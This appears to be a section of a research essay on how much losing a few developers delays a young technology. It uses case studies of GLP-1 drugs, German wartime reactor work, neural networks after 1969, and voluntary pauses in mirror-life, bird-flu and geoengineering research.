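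Two further findings are relevant to young fields. Companies whose drugs had reached phase III, the last and largest stage of testing, did not react when a rival failed in phase II, because they had enough evidence of their own. Companies also reacted less to a failure in another disease when many competitors were still testing the same mechanism. The failure raised a project's chance of stopping by about 16% when more than five such competitors were left, compared with 88% when there were five or fewer. One possible reason is that a company with many competitors expects more results soon and can wait for them. For the most closely related failures, those in the same disease, the number of competitors made no clear difference.

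#### When one exit leads to others

A diversion can set off a similar reaction if the remaining teams mistake it for bad news. Suppose they think an approach has a 50% chance of being workable. They also believe that a team would leave with a probability of 60% if the approach were unworkable, and 20% if it were workable, because teams sometimes leave for unrelated reasons. When one team leaves, Bayes' rule gives the updated chance that the approach works:

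(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

If the other two teams need at least a 40% chance of success to make the work worthwhile, they leave too. In three quarters of such cases the work would have failed anyway, so the field has lost nothing. In the remaining quarter they have abandoned something that would have worked. If three new teams start five years later, the discovery comes five years late. In the race model with a 10% hazard rate for each team, it would have been only 20 months late on average if the other two teams had continued.

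In an established field, the teams might begin 95% sure that the approach works. The same departure would lower this only to 86%, and nobody else would leave. This mechanism depends on people's uncertainty, which usually falls as a field gets older, and not just on the number of teams, so it is one of the better theoretical reasons for the equal-share version of the claim. But an equal share of a large field is many teams. A hundred teams leaving one after another would be a much stronger warning than a single departure, unless everyone could see that they had left for the same unrelated reason, such as a budget cut.

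The effect therefore depends heavily on why others think the work stopped. A company may drop a line of research for commercial reasons, as Pfizer did with GLP-1, the hormone that later obesity drugs imitate, and outsiders may not know whether there were also scientific reasons. A team that leaves publicly because it considers a technology dangerous may even persuade others that the technology will work.

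A departure can attract others when it doesn't make the work look less feasible. Krieger found that companies with few other competitors became less likely to stop their own projects when a drug for the same disease but with a different mechanism failed. Their science looked as good as before, and they had more to gain from success. The outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died were in a similar position. This is probably why people entered a subfield after a star's death but left after a failed drug trial.

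The two responses could partly cancel each other in a young field with few teams. Each departure leaves a larger prize for the teams that remain, but it may also reduce their confidence more than it would in an established field. Which effect is stronger depends on how sure those teams are that the technology is possible.

### Equal shares in young and old fields

None of these studies compared the delays caused by removing the same share of effort from young and old fields. Most of them observed established professions or industries, where trained people and rival companies were already available. They counted papers, patents or active projects, so they don't show how many months later a particular result arrived. Whether or not a subfield loses a tenth of its papers, its next important result could arrive on time or years late.

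The data on star scientists who died could probably support a closer test. Azoulay and colleagues already know what share of each subfield's papers the star wrote. A researcher could group the subfields by this share and by when work on the subject began, then see whether losing the same share had a different effect in young subfields than in old ones. The published study adjusts for a subfield's age but doesn't make this comparison, and it measures age from the date of one of the star's late papers, which may be long after the subject began. The new test would still need a way to date discoveries.

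Equal shares are also hard to define when researchers differ greatly in ability. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Professors who believe they can do a lot with extra resources should be willing to pay more for them, so Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers to estimate how productive the professors think they are. Within narrow fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 29 times as productive as one at the 10th. They regard this as a plausible upper limit, because it is based on the professors' own beliefs and on hypothetical choices.

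Such differences in productivity lengthen the average delay from random departures in small fields. As an extreme case, suppose three teams have productivities of 29, 5 and 1, and the expected wait is again 3.3 years. Losing the weakest team adds about five weeks, losing the middle one adds seven months, and losing the best one adds 16 years. These delays average about five and a half years, compared with 20 months when the teams are equally productive. In a field with a hundred teams of each kind and the same expected wait, losing a hundred at random would remove close to a third of the total capacity and cause a delay of about 20 months.

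Losing the same share of teams is therefore riskier when a field has only three, because the one that leaves may be doing nearly all the useful work. Laboratories probably differ less than individual professors do, which would reduce this extra risk. The extra risk would be the same in an old field with three teams as in a new one.

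## Technologies that lost one of their few developers

The history of a single technology shows when it arrived, which a count of papers or patents does not. This section examines the histories of drugs based on the gut hormone GLP-1, the German reactor programme of the Second World War, and neural networks after 1969. In each case, a small field lost effort early on, and the people who withdrew were not trying to delay the technology.

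### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It prompts the pancreas to release insulin, but only when blood sugar is high, so a drug that imitates it is less likely than insulin to push blood sugar dangerously low. *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs* (Friedman, 2024) credits the discovery of the hormone's active form to Joel Habener and Svetlana Mojsov at Massachusetts General Hospital, who published it in 1986. Jens Holst's group in Copenhagen reported similar findings early in 1987, and by the end of that year a London group had given the hormone to seven volunteers.

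Several academic groups were therefore working on the hormone, but few companies were. California Biotechnology, a small firm that renamed itself Scios in 1992, held an exclusive licence to the hospital's patent applications. It began developing the hormone with Pfizer in 1988.

Jeffrey Flier, a Harvard endocrinologist who worked with the start-up, later recalled his shock on hearing that Pfizer's leaders thought "there would never be another injectable therapy for diabetes" apart from insulin. Bylund quotes him in *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades* and dates Pfizer's withdrawal to 1991, after human trials in which the drug had lowered blood sugar and slowed stomach emptying. According to Bylund, the start-up then folded and the formula sat "untouched for 30 years".

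Records from the 1990s don't fit that chronology. In May 1992 BioWorld reported that Scios and Pfizer were testing the drug, which they called insulinotropin, in phase II trials. Two years later the companies renegotiated their deal, and Pfizer agreed to make milestone payments in exchange for lower royalties, according to BioCentury's *Scios Nova Inc. deal* (1994). Scios, by then renamed Scios Nova, told investors in its report for 1994 that Pfizer was continuing the trials.

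Pfizer gave up its licence only in 1996, according to Scios' *Form 10-K* (1997), but Craig (1997) reported that Scios had ended the partnership and that the phase II studies would continue. Pfizer had already brought in the Danish insulin maker Novo Nordisk as a collaborator. After a three-month review, Novo took over the exclusive licence. BioCentury's *Scios, Novo Nordisk deal* (1996) reported the agreement that September. Bylund dates Novo's licence to 1992, four years too early.

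Flier's memory and the company filings may both be right if Flier was describing the end of Pfizer's investment in the research team. Scios did the early work through a subsidiary, Metabolic Biosystems, and Pfizer took charge of the clinical side after several years. If Pfizer had been certain that patients would refuse injections, it would have had little reason to promise milestone payments in 1994. Still, the drug was in phase II by 1992 and had got no further by 1996, so either Pfizer was making little effort or the drug was not good enough.

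#### What still had to be solved

The drug, insulinotropin, was probably not good enough. It was a natural hormone, and half of any dose disappears from the blood within a minute or two. In 1993 doctors in Göttingen brought diabetic patients' blood sugar down to normal with a continuous drip of the hormone, but ordinary injections under the skin did little. No company has brought it to market as a diabetes drug. Nausea and vomiting also nearly ended the development of early GLP-1 drugs, according to *For Weight Loss*, before researchers learned to start patients on a low dose and raise it slowly.

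In the early 1990s, Novo Nordisk set up a group to look for new approaches. By 1995 Lotte Knudsen was leading it, and the hormone GLP-1 was one of its priorities. Her team attached a fatty acid to the hormone. The fatty acid binds to albumin, a common blood protein, and this protects the hormone from the enzyme that destroys it and slows its removal by the kidneys. *The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide* (Knudsen and Lau, 2019) describes how the chemists had to find a fatty acid and a linker that bound firmly to albumin without weakening the hormone's effect. Their first success, liraglutide, had a half-life of 13 hours. Novo reported its properties in 2000 and won approval to sell it for diabetes in 2010. For its successor, semaglutide, the chemists tested thousands of combinations and reached a half-life of a week.

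Amylin Pharmaceuticals won approval sooner with a different molecule. John Eng had found a peptide in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, that acts on the same receptor as GLP-1 and has a half-life of more than two hours. Amylin licensed it in 1996 and took Eli Lilly as a partner in 2002. In April 2005 the peptide, named exenatide, became the first drug that acts on the GLP-1 receptor to win US approval.

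These dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose Pfizer had committed in 1991 to making a longer-lasting version of the hormone. Amylin took about nine years from licence to approval, and at that pace Pfizer would have had a drug in 2000, five years before exenatide. But Amylin began with a molecule that was already stable, and Pfizer would have had to design one. Biochemists did not establish how the body breaks down GLP-1 until the mid-1990s. If Pfizer had needed that knowledge and started in 1995, it would have had a drug in 2004, only a year before exenatide. Novo took about 15 years, from 1995 to 2010. At that pace, even a start in 1991 would have produced a drug in 2006, after exenatide.

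The first diabetes drug was therefore probably delayed by between zero and five years, far less than thirty. The chemistry makes the lower half of that range more likely.

Pfizer's final departure may even have helped the field, because while Pfizer held exclusive rights to the hormone, Novo could work on it only as Pfizer's collaborator. Like the buyers who close competing drug projects, a company that keeps the rights and does little with them can hold up a field more than one that leaves. Amylin was less exposed to this problem because it was working on a different molecule, which came from a lizard.

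#### Doubts about the market

Flier's account implies that a different decision by Pfizer's executives would have changed the outcome, but other companies had similar doubts. In 1996 Richard DiMarchi and colleagues at Lilly applied for a patent on using this type of drug to treat obesity. Lilly received the patent in 2003 but did nothing with it because its managers held that "obesity is not a disease", as DiMarchi recalled in a lecture covered by ConscienHealth's *The Patent for GLP-1 in Obesity That No One Cared About* (2025). Knudsen met resistance inside Novo when she wanted to test liraglutide for weight loss. In an interview for IMS Magazine's *Where the Data Leads* (2026), Daniel Drucker, who worked on the hormone in Habener's laboratory, also blames the slow progress on how people regarded the existing treatments.

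Companies had some reason to be wary of weight-loss drugs, given their history. In the 1990s a popular combination called fen-phen damaged some patients' heart valves. Timmerman Report's *The Tao of Drucker* argues that GLP-1 drugs suited large companies, which had the time, money and range of expertise to deal with such problems. That would make a company like Pfizer hard to replace. But Novo was also large, and Amylin found a large partner three years before approval.

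The first approval for obesity came nine years after the first for diabetes (Drucker, 2024). Researchers in Denmark had patented the hormone's effect on appetite with Novo in November 1996, according to *Reflections on the discovery GLP-1 as a satiety hormone*, so by then the idea existed and a company was interested in it. Pfizer had been studying diabetes, so its departure could have delayed the obesity drugs only indirectly. If an earlier diabetes drug had made patients lose weight, managers at other companies might have changed their minds sooner.

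### The German reactor programme

The reactors physicists were planning in 1940 needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium atoms more readily. A moderator must absorb very few neutrons. Graphite was cheap but had to be extremely pure. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbed fewer neutrons, but only one plant in the world, in Norway, made it in quantity.

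Teams in the United States, Germany, France and Britain were working on the problem. The French team, under Frédéric Joliot, was among the leaders until Germany invaded in 1940. Two of its members then took most of the world's heavy water to England and continued their work there.

At Columbia University, Leo Szilard suspected that traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, would spoil ordinary graphite, and he pressed manufacturers for a purer grade. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements there showed that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret from Germany. By Szilard's account, Fermi found this absurd and lost his temper, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, took Szilard's side.

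In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured a sample of industrial graphite that he believed to be very pure. It absorbed about twice as many neutrons as pure carbon does, too many for a graphite reactor running on natural uranium to work. The most likely explanation is that the sample contained impurities such as boron. The German programme dropped graphite and relied on heavy water from occupied Norway.

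#### Whether the measurement decided the outcome

In the best-known account, Bothe's mistake and Szilard's secrecy together misled the Germans. Richard Rhodes gives a similar account in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). If Fermi had published, Bothe would have seen a figure that contradicted his own and would probably have looked for the reason.

The historian Mark Walker disagrees in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Wilhelm Hanle, another physicist in the programme, worked out in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and told the Army how to make cleaner graphite. The Army judged that producing enough of it would cost too much, and the Norwegian plant seemed able to supply heavy water more cheaply. On this account, Germany gave up graphite because of cost, and the Army would have learned little from Fermi's figure because Hanle had already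 given it the correct explanation.

Hanle's report is strong but not conclusive evidence against the popular version. A published American result would have come months earlier and from a more famous physicist. It would also have shown that a rival was taking graphite seriously, which might have changed the Army's view of what was worth funding.

Heavy water was a reasonable choice, and American physicists had a heavy-water reactor running by May 1944. But the Germans lacked a secure supply. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the plant's heavy-water equipment in February 1943, American aircraft bombed the site that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock.

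The German programme also had only about 70 scientists, many of them part-time, while the American bomb project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Early in 1942 German Army officials concluded that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and handed it to a civilian research council. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues what they needed, and was surprised by how little they requested.

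Using graphite would not have removed these limits, and a graphite reactor might have reached them sooner. The first American reactor, which started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, contained more than 300 tonnes of graphite and over 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. The last German experiment, at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, used about 1.5 tonnes each of uranium and heavy water. It fell short of a self-sustaining reaction and would have needed to be about 50% larger to achieve one.

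Germany's choice of moderator didn't delay the world's first reactor, which was American, but it may have delayed Germany's own. Fermi's team took about two years and seven months to go from the graphite measurement to a working reactor. If Germany could have matched that pace, which is a generous assumption, Bothe's colleagues would have finished in about August 1943. They still had no working reactor when Allied troops arrived in April 1945, so on that assumption the switch from graphite delayed them by at least 20 months. If shortages of money, staff and uranium would have stopped a graphite reactor as well, the switch made no difference.

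Secrecy worked in 1940 because everyone who had the result was in one laboratory. It had failed the year before, when Szilard asked Joliot's group to hold back its finding that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a possible chain reaction. The group published in April 1939, and within days scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to German officials about the uses of atomic energy. The agreements in which whole fields paused their own research had the same problem, because they needed everyone's consent.

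### Neural networks after 1969

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built a machine that learned to sort simple images. His *perceptron* multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results, and gave one answer if the total exceeded a threshold and another if it didn't. After each mistake it changed the weights slightly.

A single layer of such units has strict limits, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest example is a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should respond when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, it needs:

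w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, θ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can work.

Researchers knew at the time that adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. But they lacked a good way to train the middle layer, because nobody could tell which of its weights had caused a mistake. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending their analysis to several layers was an important problem, but their intuitive judgement was that "the extension is sterile".

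#### Who stopped, and why

The usual story is that this book killed the field. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined that story in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), partly by interviewing the people involved. Three American groups had been the most prominent: Rosenblatt's, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University, and Charles Rosen's at the nearby Stanford Research Institute.

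Widrow's and Rosen's groups had largely stopped working on neural networks before 1969. Widrow's group had failed to find a satisfactory way to train several layers and turned to adaptive filters, which clean up signals and soon had commercial uses. Rosen's group turned to Shakey, a mobile robot that relied mainly on symbolic reasoning. Rosenblatt had less and less funding, spent much of the late 1960s studying memory in rats, and died in a boating accident in 1971. There were also smaller groups in Europe and Japan, so it is hard to say what share of the field stopped.

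The book came out after the departures, so it cannot have caused them, but Minsky and Papert may still have contributed. They had been circulating their arguments since the middle of the decade, when they were also competing for research money. Olazaran concludes that the book helped to make an existing decline look final and justified. In a new edition in 1988, Minsky and Papert argued in their defence that progress had already almost stopped for lack of adequate theory. They were not neutral, but the experience of Widrow's group supports their account.

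Researchers outside those three groups still published on neural networks during the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1980 Fukushima described a network with many layers for recognising shapes, similar to later image-recognition systems.

The missing training method was *backpropagation*. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the error at the output and calculate how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general calculation in 1970 but didn't apply it to neural networks. In his 1974 Harvard thesis, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train them, but hardly anyone noticed. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions of the method in 1985, and David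 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

The departures may have slowed the search for a training method, though Werbos, who was outside the old groups, found one within five years of the book. They more clearly reduced the number of people who could recognise what he had done. If a healthy field had picked up his thesis at once, the method would have spread about 12 years earlier.

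#### Whether computers were fast enough

Inventing the training method earlier would have been of limited use, because computers were too slow to train large networks. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that large networks worked. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, which together could perform about 3 trillion operations a second. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, could perform about 160 million. If both ran at the same fraction of their top speed, the Cray would have needed around 300 years for the same training.

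Computers of the 1970s could have handled smaller tasks. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. The training took three days on a workstation roughly a hundredth as fast as a Cray-1, so a Cray-1 could have done it in about an hour. But a Cray cost millions of dollars, and few neural network researchers of the 1970s could have got time on one. Researchers would also have had to collect and digitise thousands of examples.

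The possible delay therefore depends heavily on the milestone. Losing the early groups might have delayed a practical digit reader by up to a dozen years, or by much less if researchers had to wait for cheap workstations anyway. The delay to AlexNet was probably small, because other industries, above all video games, paid for the graphics cards, and such growth from outside tends to make up early losses. But researchers with an extra decade of experience might have found ways to get similar results from less computing power, and nobody can say how much less.

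### Telling the lost team from the bottleneck

Suppose a technology needs both a team's result, which would be ready at time A, and something else, such as fast computers, which will be ready at time B. It arrives at whichever date is later. If a departure postpones the team's result by d years, then:

delay = max(A + d, B) − max(A, B)

With a training method that arrives in 1986 instead of 1974, the delay is 12 years if suitable computers were ready by 1974. It is two years if they were ready in 1984, and zero if they were not ready until 1990. Historians usually know when the team left and when the technology arrived, but have to guess the other dates, so their estimates spread widely:

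| Lost effort | What else stood in the way | Shortest plausible delay | Longest plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's work on GLP-1 | The hormone's short life in the blood, nausea, doubts about the market | None | About 5 years, for the first diabetes drug |
| German work on graphite | Shortages of money, staff and uranium | None | At least 20 months, for a German reactor |
| The main American neural network groups | No training method, slow and costly computers | None | About 12 years, for the spread of backpropagation |

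Developers often leave because of the bottleneck, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of the two. Widrow's group left neural networks partly because it could not train several layers, and the German Army gave up graphite because of the cost of purifying it. When a team leaves because the work is stuck, the next years would have been slow anyway, so blaming them on the departure exaggerates the delay it caused. Studies of sudden deaths avoid this problem.

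But how soon a bottleneck is removed can depend on the people working on it. Knudsen's team removed the main obstacle to a GLP-1 drug by finding a way to make the hormone last longer in the body. If Pfizer had put a similar team on the problem in 1991, that team might have removed the obstacle sooner.

The progress of those who carried on gives some indication of whether the loss of a developer or the difficulty of the problem mattered more. Novo Nordisk had money, a licence and a determined team, and still needed about 15 years, so the GLP-1 problem was hard whoever worked on it. The Americans solved the graphite impurity problem quickly once they committed to it, which suggests that Germany lacked commitment or resources rather than that it faced a physical obstacle. The neural network evidence is mixed. A graduate student found the training method with little support, so it must have been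 achievable, but it then went largely unused for a decade.

People are also more likely to write about a departure when the technology later turns out to be important and seems to have come late. They pay less attention to a field that lost a team and still delivered on time, so famous cases probably exaggerate the usual delay. Like the lists of inventions, these cases leave out technologies that never arrived.

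## Fields whose few researchers chose to stop

Pfizer, the German Army and the early neural network groups each dropped a technology because it looked unprofitable, unaffordable or stuck. Occasionally, researchers have dropped one because they feared what would happen if it worked. Their experience gives some idea of whether the few people in a young field can deliberately delay it, and for how long.

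### Mirror life

The clearest example is *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Many biological molecules are *chiral*, meaning they can exist in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves. Every known organism builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could grow much as an ordinary bacterium does, but it might escape immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria, because both detect bacteria largely through chiral molecules. Evolution cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so mirror life will exist only if somebody builds it.

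In 2019 many biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria. That February, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists held a workshop to find daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, according to Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. They chose mirror bacteria, which might manufacture new kinds of drugs and reveal something about the origin of life. Later that year the foundation awarded $4 million over four years to five researchers at different institutions, according to Dillon in *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*. The aim was to make mirror molecules routinely, as a step towards starting up a mirror cell. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

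Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger of an escaped mirror organism in 1992, but few people took it seriously while the technology seemed remote. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the 2019 workshop, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. Chemists who made mirror molecules didn't know how close biologists were to building cells from scratch, and the biologists knew as little about the chemists' progress. The people who could most easily have stopped did not yet see a reason to, which is the early ignorance that Collingridge described.

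Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began looking into the risk from mirror cells in 2019 with money from a charitable funder. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping he would find a mistake. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't find one either. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the five researchers on the 2019 grant. Common Dreams reported in December 2024 that she had been working on a mirror cell and had "changed track" in 2023.

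That month, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects and recommended preventing anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Four of the five researchers on the 2019 grant signed, as did the biochemist Michael Kay, who had also hoped to help create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Nobody seems to have counted the whole field, but the signatories clearly included a large share of it.

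Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. A few months later, two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their group knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. More meetings followed in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

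Government restrictions remain limited. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy against funding several kinds of high-risk biology. These include mirror life, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). The article adds that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research. The policy covers only federally supported work. Officials will consider what to do about private research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

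In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) still reported no known group trying to build a mirror organism. That November, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that creating one was ten to 30 years away. Two of the 38 had given the same range in 2025. The range is far too wide to show whether the departures have delayed anything.

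#### The work that continues

Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that making mirror life would take both ingredients and a recipe. The ingredients are mirror versions of a cell's many parts. The recipe is a method for assembling a living cell from non-living parts. Nobody has managed this even with ordinary molecules. People are working on both for reasons other than making mirror life. Dozens of groups, including drug companies, make mirror proteins, DNA and RNA because the body breaks them down slowly. Other laboratories are trying to build ordinary synthetic cells to understand how life works. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on mirror molecules that serve other purposes, and think much synthetic cell research should continue.

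Much of the progress towards mirror life is growth from outside. Suppose the recipe is available in 2040 and the last ingredients in 2045, and assembly takes five years. Mirror life would then be possible in 2050. If the teams that left in 2024 would have spent the next two decades waiting for those ingredients, their departure has caused almost no delay so far. But if nobody starts the assembly until 2060, mirror life arrives 15 years late. Most of the delay therefore depends on people who have not yet had to choose whether to work on it, some of whom are still at school.

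If the departing teams had stayed, though, they might have sped up work on the ingredients or brought the chemists and the cell builders together sooner. Their warning may have done some of that anyway, since each group learned from it what the other had achieved.

The most important step may be building a mirror *ribosome*. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and each contains more than 50 proteins and intricately folded RNA. Chemists currently have to make mirror proteins piece by piece, and the Centre for Future Generations calls making them on a larger scale a bottleneck. A working mirror ribosome could make them far more efficiently, and Adamala thinks the remaining steps would then be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016. If few other laboratories are attempting it, Zhu's decision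 to continue may affect when the first mirror cell is made more than the decisions of people who only hoped to make one someday.

#### Zhu's objection

Zhu (2025) agrees that people should not make dangerous organisms, but thinks it is much too early for hard limits on basic research. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds or thousands of components, some of which biologists have not yet described, and all would have to fold correctly and be in the right place at the right time. Zhu's ribosome, if it works, will make only small proteins of around 300 amino acids, but it could speed up the search for drugs. Dozens of mirror molecules are already in development as treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases.

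Zhu proposes waiting until someone has assembled an ordinary self-copying cell from biological parts. Making the mirror version from scratch would be much harder, so governments would still have time to act and would know more about what to forbid.

Much of this is persuasive. If mirror life is decades away whatever anyone does, stopping useful chemistry now gives up drugs in return for little delay. Zhu and the 38 also disagree less than the argument suggests, because the 38 left most of this chemistry alone in their article. Their serious disagreement is over the ribosome. Zhu compares early limits to banning gene cloning long before it produced insulin. But a short, narrow pause need not set a young field back very much. Geneticists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules, and American regulators still approved insulin from engineered bacteria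 in 1982.

The checkpoint's weakness is that more people may be able to make mirror life by the time the checkpoint arrives. A United Nations scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. Zhu's plan gives governments better information but may leave them with more laboratories to persuade.

### Why restraint is easier with few actors

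If each of n actors independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that all of them abstain is:

chance that nobody goes ahead = (1 − p)^n

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine several well-meaning actors who each estimate whether an action would do more good than harm. The estimates contain random errors, and the action happens if even one actor takes it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average one. If each actor has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful action as worthwhile, the probability that all abstain is 59% with five actors but only 0.5% with fifty.

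Actors can change their minds. If each of five actors has an independent 10% chance of going ahead every year, they make fifty decisions in a decade, and the chance that all of them abstain throughout is about 0.5%. A small field can hold back for long only if each member's yearly chance of going ahead is much lower than 10%.

| Number of actors | All abstain, one decision at 10% each | All abstain for ten years, 10% a year each | All abstain for ten years, 1% a year each |
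|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 50 | 0.5% | Practically zero | 0.7% |

These figures hold only if the actors decide independently, which is plainly false of mirror life. Relman, Adamala and Glass talked to one another, read the same evidence and came to the same view. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a reassuring argument appears. If it does, each actor is 50% likely to go ahead, and otherwise nobody does. Each actor's overall chance of going ahead is still 10%, but the chance that all of them abstain is now 81% with five actors and 80% with fifty. The number of actors hardly matters, because they hold back or go ahead largely together.

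Researchers who stop for a shared reason can also resume together if that reason weakens. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. If new experiments supported him, many of the people who gave up work on mirror life might return to it at about the same time. That would be reasonable, since most of them said they would reconsider if the evidence changed.

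The relevant number of actors also includes everyone with the skill and money to start, not just the teams already at work. Creating mirror life takes so much of both that a handful of funders can stop most attempts, and the scientists who left the field can still advise those funders. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders moved into subfields after their star scientists died, but the leading figures in mirror biology are alive and telling newcomers to stay out.

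Researchers who stop work on a technology can delay it even if others continue. In the race model, where each team has a 10% hazard rate, the expected wait is two years with five teams and ten years if four of them stop.

None of this depends directly on a field's age, but p may well rise with age, as actors acquire investors, customers and staff who would lose out if the work stopped. If p is 2% when a field is young, there is a 90% chance that five actors all abstain. Mirror-life researchers had no product to give up, and the 2019 grant had already ended when the warning appeared.

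### The pause in bird flu research

Influenza researchers had much more to lose from stopping. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Many people feared that the new viruses would escape or somebody would copy the work.

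On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers wrote to *Nature* and *Science* to announce a 60-day pause. It lasted just over a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over for laboratories in countries that had settled the conditions for such work. Researchers in the United States, or with US funding, had to wait a little longer for new government rules.

The pause held with 39 signatories, although the simple formula makes that very unlikely at 10% each. The signatories had agreed openly and only for a short time, so their decisions were far from independent. Most of them also had no ferret experiment of this kind to give up. The two teams that had gone furthest both signed, and their participation mattered far more than the number of signatories.

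The delay was small, since both teams had already done their main experiments and published their papers in May and June 2012, during the pause. Follow-up work probably slipped by about a year. The researchers kept their laboratories and staff and had never intended to leave the subject. Their letter defended the research as important for public health, and they wanted time to explain its benefits while governments decided on rules. By contrast, Adamala and her colleagues set no date for resuming because they thought the goal itself was wrong.

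The US government later held up the research for longer than the scientists had. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or two related groups of coronavirus more dangerous. It lifted the restriction in December 2017, but news that both flu teams had permission to resume came only in 2019. The July 2026 policy is broader. According to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it again refuses federal money for work that makes a dangerous agent more transmissible. A single funder that supports much of a field can impose a pause without persuading 39 scientists to stop, though laboratories with other sources of money can carry on.

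### The cancelled geoengineering experiment

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In 2014 researchers at Harvard University proposed a small outdoor test, later known as SCoPEx. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would release up to about two kilograms of a substance such as powdered chalk, and instruments would measure how the particles behaved. The amount was too small to affect the climate.

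The team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected. In March 2021 the project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the Swedish public, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Outside opposition played a larger part here than in mirror life, so stopping was only partly the researchers' choice.

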